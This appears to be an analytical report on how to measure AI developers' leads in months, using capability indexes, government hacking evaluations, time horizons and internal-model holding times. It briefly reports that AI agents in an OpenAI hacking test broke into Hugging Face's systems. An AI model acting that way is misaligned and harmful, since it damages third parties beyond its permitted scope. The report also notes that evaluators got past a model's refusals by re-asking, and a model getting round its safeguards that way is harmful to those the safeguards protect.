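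The best estimate is that OpenAI and Anthropic were between a few weeks and three months apart during 2026, and level by October. In August, most other large developers were about five or six months behind the first company to have reached their level. Ho and colleagues found a similar spread in late 2025. The ten best models, from developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier moved 0.55 units a year, which puts them within about four and a half months of each other.

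For the United States against China, the horizontal method works on every Chinese model that set a national record, whether or not its weights were public. In Epoch AI's September data there were six between January and July 2026:

| Chinese model | Released | First American model with the same score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 31 | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
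| GLM-5.1 | April 7 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The median lag is about five months. Raschka's calculation, which uses a different set of scores, suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro had cut the lag to about two months by the day its weights came out. If Chinese developers tune their models for public tests more than American developers do, the real lag is longer than either figure.

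### Chatbot ratings and percentages

Some comparisons between the United States and China use LM Arena's ratings, which come from users' votes. In the 2026 AI Index, the best American model was 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one. People often quote this as a lead of 2.7%, which makes the models sound almost identical.

The percentage is meaningless because it comes from dividing 39 by a rating of about 1,460, and the zero of the rating scale is as arbitrary as the zero of the ECI. LM Arena could shrink the percentage gap to 1.6% by adding 1,000 to every rating, or raise it to 8.4% by subtracting 1,000, without changing any votes.

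The 39 points do show how often the leader wins, by the Elo formula:

chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 39 points, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is about 56%, and that chance depends only on the gap. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when an American model first had a rating of about 1,460, or how quickly the best ratings rise. LM Arena voters also judge short conversations, so two models can have nearly equal ratings and still differ greatly on work that takes hours.

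### Saturated, leaked and practised tests

When a benchmark is saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum, small differences in score look like large differences in time. If ARC-AGI were the only benchmark in the index, a rise from 50% to 51% would add 0.2 points of capability, or five days of progress, while a rise from 97% to 98% would add two points, or more than seven weeks. A few ambiguous questions or one lucky run can easily produce a difference of one percentage point, so the calculated lead is mostly noise near the top of a test.

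Tests that are much too hard cause the same problem as tests that are too easy. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because so few models have done well on them. An index works best with many tests on which the leading models get mid-range scores, but these are the first tests to run out.

Leaked questions are harder to correct for. If a benchmark's questions and answers appear on the web, a model may learn them in training and reproduce them. *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the company left out one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it couldn't resolve its doubts about leaked material. On a well-known programming benchmark, the model still had an advantage after Anthropic removed the problems the model might have memorised. A leak distorts the estimated lead only if it helps one developer's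 model more than another's, but outsiders rarely know which models were trained on the leaked material.

A developer can also train a model on problems that resemble a test without seeing the test itself, which may partly explain why open-weight models do worse on private questions. To limit the effect of developers publishing only their best results, Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes results for others from independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable scores as well as favorable ones.

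Specialisation creates a similar difficulty, even when no one games a test. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did the opposite. A single score hides these differences. If the index contained more programming tests, Anthropic's lead would probably grow without any change in its models.

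Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does before answering. Many models have a setting for this, and more reasoning costs more money. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 with no reasoning and 142.4 with a lot of it. At 14 points a year, that 4.4-point difference is almost four months, as large as Epoch AI's main estimate of the open-weight lag. A company can therefore add months to its apparent lead by comparing its own model at the highest reasoning setting with a rival's at an ordinary one. Epoch AI now publishes one general score per model, but readers still need to check which settings were used for benchmark tables in product announcements.

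### Anthropic's private index

AI developers can build indexes of their own, with tests that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one, which adapts Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company used it to ask whether its progress had sped up. It drew one trend line through its best models up to a chosen break point and another from that point on, then compared the two:

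speed-up = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it

Anthropic tried the calculation with three break points, at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the rates behind both ends of the range:

| Break point | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up | Time to gain eight points at the later rate |
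|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times | 3.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times | 1.4 months |

The larger figure has very little evidence behind it because, with the break at Opus 4.6, the second line depends on a single new model, released two months later. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. That doesn't disprove a speed-up, since Opus 4.7 was never Anthropic's strongest model, but 67 points a year was clearly not the company's new normal pace.

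The choice of break point would matter just as much for estimating a lead. If the index put a rival eight points behind Anthropic, the lead would be six months at the old rate of about 15.7 points a year. At the later rates, it would be either a little over three months or six weeks. A given gap represents fewer months when progress is faster, so a company can't use one jump to claim both a dramatic acceleration and a long lead calculated at the old rate.

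Anthropic acknowledged that most of the index's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's score very uncertain. The company's greatest doubt was about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. To gauge this, it recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This check can show whether the result depends on a few benchmarks, but not whether the whole collection is slanted, as it might be if Anthropic mostly builds tests for the skills it works hardest on.

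The company also warned that only a few tests and models connect its internal scores with its rivals'. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing one Claude model with another than for comparing Claude with GPT or Gemini. If Anthropic quoted a lead in months based on the index, outsiders could not check the figure without the private tests.

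## Head-to-head tests by governments and independent evaluators

Testers outside the AI companies can avoid some of these problems by running several companies' models on unpublished tasks of their own. The companies can't choose which results to publish, and they have little chance to train on the questions. By DeepSeek's own figures, its open-weight model V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put the lag at about eight months, using a set of tests that included unpublished ones.

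### What equal conditions leave unequal

A fair test gives every model the same tasks, tools and budget, but the budget can be equal in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or in money. AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens for each attack on a simulated company network. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model 71 times. If each run had a 5% chance of success, 71 runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success. A model that is months behind on equal tokens may therefore be much closer on equal spending, provided it has some chance of finishing the task.

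It is also hard to give models equal tools. For tasks that take many steps, CAISI connects every model to the same standard program, which lets it run commands and see the results. METR, a non-profit group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, first tries each model on a few practice tasks and then picks the program that suits it. The choices include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Identical tools can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work with different ones. Choosing tools separately avoids this, but the result then depends on how much effort the testers put into each model. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup for them.

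Safeguards can also make a model look weaker than it is. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The safeguards on closed models are often harder to get around, so testers usually need the developer to switch them off. If one company agrees and another doesn't, the second company's model may score lower even if it is just as capable.

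Developers also control what testers can see and publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but outsiders often need the same information to judge the company's lead.

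Even with perfect access, a tester may choose a mix of tasks that happens to suit one company's training, and that choice could decide which company comes first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the ECI by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with a score of 170, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

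### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found that the company's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

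The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than the American models and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. A buyer might care about both flaws, but neither belongs in an estimate of the lead, because a model can have them and still be as capable as its rivals.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models by about eight months, the time since OpenAI had released GPT-5, the closest earlier American model in capability. CAISI fitted a curve much like the ECI's, but to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and with the same slope for every task. It scaled the results so that every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore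 succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Most of the lag comes from three of the nine benchmarks for which CAISI published scores:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming (average) | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
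| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, largely unpublished) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's claim to have matched Opus 4.6 was fair on the six public benchmarks, but its model trailed by at least 14 percentage points on each of the other three.

CAISI may have found a long lag because it chose tests on which DeepSeek does badly. It gives equal weight to five fields, and in its published scores cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each rest on a single benchmark, so one bad result in either field counts for a lot. CAISI used 16 benchmarks to calculate the lag itself, which may make that figure less skewed. It is also part of a government that wants American AI to stay ahead. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it can't have dropped the ones that favoured DeepSeek, but the tests it chose could still have favoured American models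 from the start.

There are good reasons to take the three unfavourable benchmarks seriously, though. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of the public tests, so it evidently hadn't set the model up badly. The public tests also have little room left to show a difference. On the three mathematics contests among them, all three models scored between 92% and 100%. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag also agrees with the LessWrong analysis, which found eight to ten months on private benchmarks. DeepSeek's estimate of two months is reasonable for hard exam questions, but CAISI's is probably closer for unfamiliar work that takes many steps.

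The choice of tests changes the estimated lag by six months, a disagreement that CAISI's published margin of error doesn't cover. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score has a 95% margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American models gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the published margin equals about two weeks of progress.

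### AISI's open-weight gap

In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it warned against applying the finding to other abilities. News of the finding spread in August with Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), whose headline leaves out that the finding is only about hacking.

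The range of four to seven months runs from the shortest lag AISI measured, on short hacking tasks, to the longest, on simulated networks, so it isn't a margin of error. AISI used 70 short tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for those with one to three years in security, 19 for those with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, or 350 in all. If the attempts were independent, the success rates of two models that each succeed about half the time would have to differ by about 7 percentage points for the difference to be clear, or by about 22 points on the expert tasks, where each model had only 40 attempts. The overall comparison is therefore fairly solid, but the comparison on expert tasks, which matter most for judging dangerous abilities, is weak.

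The token limit was another possible weakness, because a tight limit penalises models that need more tokens to finish a task. AISI initially allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. This makes it less likely that the lag depended on the token limit.

The simulated networks show less clearly why a model falls behind, because AISI can't tell from the number of steps completed whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

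With AISI's results, there are five estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| Source of the estimate | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | Simulated company network | More than 7 |
| CAISI | Five fields, public and unpublished tests | About 8 |

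All five concern the same model, so the passage of time explains none of the spread. The lag is greater on long or unpublished tasks.

### A setup error in AISI's hardest test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. Its earlier networks had a weak path for the models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

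| Model | Runs that solved the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in the headline refer to a single run. The median run took about three times as long.

A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. If all three had the same extra access, the comparison between them still holds, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with this help. But the results don't show whether the two stronger models could have broken in from the intended starting point. The test also had no defenders, and OpenAI's safeguards were off.

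The error will matter more when AISI compares OpenAI with its rivals, whose models it expects to test. If AISI fixes the error first and a Google model then fails, Google could be behind OpenAI, or its model could have faced a harder network. To avoid this ambiguity, AISI would have to retest GPT-6.2 Astra on the corrected network or leave the error in place for everyone. Until AISI has tested rivals' models on the same network, Zero Energy is evidence of how quickly OpenAI's models improved, but it can't show whether OpenAI leads anyone.

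The test may also have become too easy already. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never solved the network, while GPT-6 Astra, released by mid-September, roughly two months later, always did. Time and cost can still partly separate models that always solve it. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's time. But turning a difference in hours into a lead in months would require results from many more models.

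### METR's time horizons in months

METR's measure is easier to convert into months. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times per task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model succeeds half the time on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

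Horizons have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, so the number of doublings between two models can be converted into time:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon)

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings, which is 1 if the leader's horizon is twice as long and 2 if it is four times as long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a leader with a horizon twice as long is 3.6 months ahead. If the confidence interval for a horizon runs from half the estimate to double it, it spans two doublings, or 7.2 months.

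METR's figures for two rivals in August 2025 show that the possible error can be larger than the lead. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5's horizon was 1.25 times as long, or 0.32 doublings, a lead of 1.1 months. If each true horizon could be anywhere from half to double METR's figure, and the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the lead is √2 doublings, or 5.1 months. GPT-5 could then have been about six months ahead of Grok 4 or four months behind it.

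The uncertainty grew as models improved, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is really hard to tell models of this level apart. The same formula converts METR's intervals into months:

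| Comparison | Ratio | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's horizon and Grok 4's | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Upper limit and estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Upper limit and estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Upper and lower limits for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.5 | 13.1 |

If a rival had the same estimated time horizon as Opus 4.6, and METR knew the rival's true horizon perfectly, Anthropic could still have been almost nine months ahead or more than four months behind. If the rival's horizon were as uncertain as Opus 4.6's, the margin of error on the lead would be about nine months in either direction.

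Testing on more tasks reduces the uncertainty. METR (2026) increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the upper part of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 7.7 months to 4.3. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so most of the human times at the top of the range were not measured.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for one model's lead over another than for either model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those estimates could plausibly move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, so the ratio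 between two models' horizons, and therefore the lead, stays the same.

Comparing two models task by task should also give a more precise estimate of the lead than comparing their published horizons. Both models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and part of the error cancels out. The margins of five and nine months do not reflect this, so they are probably too wide. METR publishes its raw data, so an outsider could make this comparison for any two models in the data.

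Estimates of the doubling time vary, and the lead in months varies with them. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 is about two months instead of 1.1. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time on a similar measure for hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026. That revision would cut the lead of a model with twice its rival's horizon from eight months to 4.7, even if neither model had changed.

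Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated horizons for 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If one model has a horizon of five minutes and another 20, the formula gives a lead of 7.2 months for what may be a small difference in ability. Fithian found that the relationship between task length and difficulty is nearly regular above 30 minutes, so this hardly affects comparisons between today's best models.

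### Which wrong claims these tests could catch

AISI's tests exposed the clearest error by a developer. AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 a week after the model's release and 23 days after Graham's estimate, and they were precise enough to cast doubt on his minimum estimate of six months. METR's time horizons couldn't have done this, because when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it still had no figure for GPT-5.5.

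CAISI was almost as fast with DeepSeek, testing V4 Pro in April and publishing on May 1. An outsider who had believed DeepSeek's figures could have learned within weeks of the release that the lag might be eight months instead of two. CAISI's result can't show where in that range the lag falls for any particular kind of work, but it would refute a claim that the model had caught up in every area.

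METR was faster still in August 2025. It already had time horizons for GPT-5 and the standard Grok 4 when Musk said that Grok 4 Heavy had been smarter two weeks earlier than GPT-5 was when he spoke. But METR hadn't measured Heavy, and its margin of error of about five months is far too large to settle a dispute about a two-week lead. METR could more plausibly have caught Zuckerberg's miss of seven months or more, but it didn't publish a time horizon for Llama 4. METR tests the models it has time for, and each one takes at least a week or two.

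| Method | Typical delay | Smallest wrong lead it could reliably catch |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | One week to several months after release | Perhaps 3 months, for hacking only |
| CAISI's tests across five fields | A few weeks, for the models it chooses | Perhaps 3 months on its own tests, 6 if the choice of tests is in dispute |
| METR's published horizons | From release day to several weeks | About 5 months for mid-2025 models, 9 or more for early 2026 ones |

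The last column is a judgement, except for METR's figures, which follow from the intervals.

None of these tests can confirm that a company is one month ahead. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing METR's margin of error from five months to one would take about 26 times as many tasks, or nearly 6,000. Comparing the models task by task would lower that number, but METR would still need many more long tasks than the 31 it had in January 2026. Kinniment and colleagues have since added harder tasks, on which the best public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 100 hours in about seven months, and METR will need longer tasks again.

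## Unreleased models, computing power and copying

Independent tests mostly cover models that outsiders can use, but developers also work with models they haven't released. The holding time runs from when a developer first has a capability internally to when it first releases a model with that capability. If the internal model never comes out, the holding time ends when the developer releases another model at least as capable. Public comparisons don't account for holding time, and a company that knows about its own internal models but not its competitors' can misjudge its lead by months.

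### Internal models against released ones

A company that compares its own internal model with a rival's released one overstates its lead:

lead as the company sees it = true lead + rival's holding time

Suppose company A reaches some capability in January, and company B reaches it in February but keeps its model private until June. A's true lead is one month, but A sees no equal model for five months, so it may think it is five months ahead.

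B can make the same mistake. If A also holds its model for four months and releases it in May, B sees an equal model three months after building its own and thinks it leads by three months. Both companies can honestly claim to be ahead, and their claimed leads always add up to the two holding times combined.

Outsiders make a different error, because they compare one release with another:

lead as outsiders see it = true lead + rival's holding time − own holding time

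The errors cancel out if both companies hold their models for equally long. If A holds its models longer, outsiders underestimate its lead and may even think B is ahead. In each row below, A's true lead is one month:

| A's holding time (months) | B's holding time | A's lead as A sees it | B's lead as B sees it | A's lead as outsiders see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
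| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

Companies know that their rivals have unreleased models, so they presumably allow for some holding time. But they have to guess how much. If A assumes that B's holding time is two months when it is really four, A still overstates its lead by two months.

Anthropic may have made this error in its April 2026 forecast, if it was judging OpenAI by the released model, GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than three weeks later, so it had probably finished most of the work on that model by the time of the forecast.

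### How long developers hold models back

Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* notes that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for ten months. The essay adds that companies have since tended to release models soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition.

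In 2026, concern about hacking lengthened some of these intervals again. Anthropic made the first version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. Selected partners got access six weeks later, on April 7. The public did not get a comparable model until June 9, when Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for trusted partners. The holding time was three and a half months, measured to general access.

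Governments can also make developers hold models longer before release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, mentions that the US government put export controls on Fable and restricted the release of GPT-5.6.

On August 14, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release. Its staff used the model heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

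It is hard to tell how far Model 2 was ahead of Anthropic's released models. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's internal capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't polish its general skills. The results of the other test are also odd, since the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than its successor, Mythos 5.

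Anthropic's disclosure covered the period up to July 15, so Model 2 existed by then. On September 1 the company released Fable 5.1, which scored about 3.5 points more than Fable 5 on the ECI. The ECI and Anthropic's own index don't match exactly, but Fable 5.1 probably surpassed Model 2 in general ability. This suggests that Anthropic had Model 2's level of general ability for at least seven weeks before releasing a model that matched it. The delay could be much longer for research skills.

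The history of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better documented, though still incomplete. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached it, and two days later gave access to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would get it "in the coming days".

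| Capability | Earliest known internal date | Release | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | About November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Mythos Preview, for partners | February 24, 2026 | April 7 | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview's level, for everyone | February 24, 2026 | June 9 (Fable 5) | 3½ months |
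| Model 2's general ability | By July 15, 2026 | Probably September 1 (Fable 5.1) | At least 7 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, for selected organisations | By August 7, 2026 | September 3 | At least 4 weeks |

The dates in the second column aren't fully comparable. A model that has just finished its main training is weaker than the released version, so the figures for GPT-4 and o1 may be too high. The last two figures are minimums because neither company has published the date of first internal use. One to four months seems a fair estimate of the typical holding time in 2026, which is as long as many of the leads that companies claim.

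o1 shows how much this can matter. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after o1-preview, but OpenAI had then had some version of the technology for about 14 months. If DeepSeek held R1 for a month, the true lead was closer to 13 months than to four. The early version of o1 was presumably much weaker, so 13 months is an upper estimate.

### Delayed releases and paused training

Astra's delay combined a late release with a pause in training. A late release shortens only the lead that outsiders see, while a pause in training delays the company's next model and shortens its true lead.

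OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks after AI agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company wrote that the new security measures had caused great cost and delays to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release was also late by "a certain number of weeks".

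The pause may have changed OpenAI's position relative to Anthropic less than it seemed at the time, because Anthropic also stopped some higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*). If both companies lost about the same amount of time, the true gap between them hardly changed. Neither has published enough detail to show which lost more.

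### Mathematics as a view of internal models

Companies sometimes reveal what an unreleased model can do by publishing its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that, before its release, the model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In December 2026, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

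A result from October is more useful for judging a lead because two companies reached it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes how an internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The model found the main algorithm on October 16. OpenAI released its own AI's refutation on October 26, according to The New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

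If Anthropic was first, it led by ten days at most on this problem. But OpenAI's model may have found its proof earlier, so the dates don't establish who was ahead. They do suggest that the two companies' internal models were close in this kind of work. However, a single problem is weak evidence, since a model may solve it by luck or because its developer spent far more on the attempt.

### Computing power as a substitute measure

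Outsiders who can't see internal models can look at what developers need to build them, above all computing power. The United States has far more of it than China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. Neither estimate shows how much computing power any single developer has, or how much of it goes into training.

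A simple calculation shows how poorly such ratios predict a lag. Suppose that a model's ability depended only on computing power and that the leader's supply grew at a steady rate. Then:

implied lag in months = 12 × ln(leader's computing power ÷ follower's) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

If the leader's supply of computing power grew fourfold a year, an 11-fold gap would mean a lag of about 21 months, and a 25-fold gap, the gap implied by Huawei's 4%, would mean 28 months. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's count, and by about five months in 2026. At that growth rate, a seven-month lag would correspond to only a 2.2-fold gap.

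Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers also have access to American chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Smuggling provides an unknown number of additional chips. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

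National totals also include the computing power used to serve customers, and a country with many customers needs more of it. A follower can put a larger share of its smaller supply into one training run. Companies with equal computing power for research may also get different amounts of work done. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

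Anthropic argues that the advantage in computing power will eventually show, because it allows more experiments, which lead to better methods. Executives at Chinese AI companies also name a shortage of chips as their main constraint. Both have a stake in the question, since Anthropic wants tighter export controls and the Chinese companies want to buy more chips. So far the evidence is against Anthropic's argument. Anthropic thinks the gap in computing power is widening, but the measured lag in 2026 was shorter than its average since 2023.

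Computing power is therefore a better guide to whether a company can keep competing than to how many months it is ahead. It may become more useful if followers lose their cheaper ways of catching up.

### Distillation, published methods and staff

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It saves the follower much of the work of finding good training examples, because the leader's model produces them. The follower cannot start until it has access to the leader's model, so a leader that waits a long time to release it also delays copying.

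Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's V3 model has also repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, but this is weaker evidence of copying because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's output, which any developer may have trained on by accident.

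These numbers show that companies thought distillation was worth considerable effort, but not how many months it saved them. Anthropic has tested its own defences, which shorten or rewrite the reasoning that users can see, by training other models on its products' outputs. The defences clearly reduced those models' gains in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. So distillation transfers some skills. Measuring the gain in months would require training the same follower model with and without the copied material and scoring both versions on an index such as the ECI. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

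Published research shortens a lead by showing followers which methods work. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Open-weight models also spread methods between competitors in both directions. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had trained R1.

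A release can help followers even if the developer explains nothing, because it shows that an approach works. Arbel and Tokson argue that o1 did this. The dates fit their account well. OpenAI had the technology for ten months before it released o1-preview, and no rival released an equivalent in that time. DeepSeek released one about four months after o1-preview. But other developers may already have been working on reasoning models, in which case the release saved them less time than the dates suggest.

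Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. A trailing company that avoids a failed training run could save weeks and a great deal of money. This effect is hard to measure. Meta, for example, went from about seven months behind in April 2025 to about four a year later, after hiring heavily from outside, but it was also spending billions on its AI effort.

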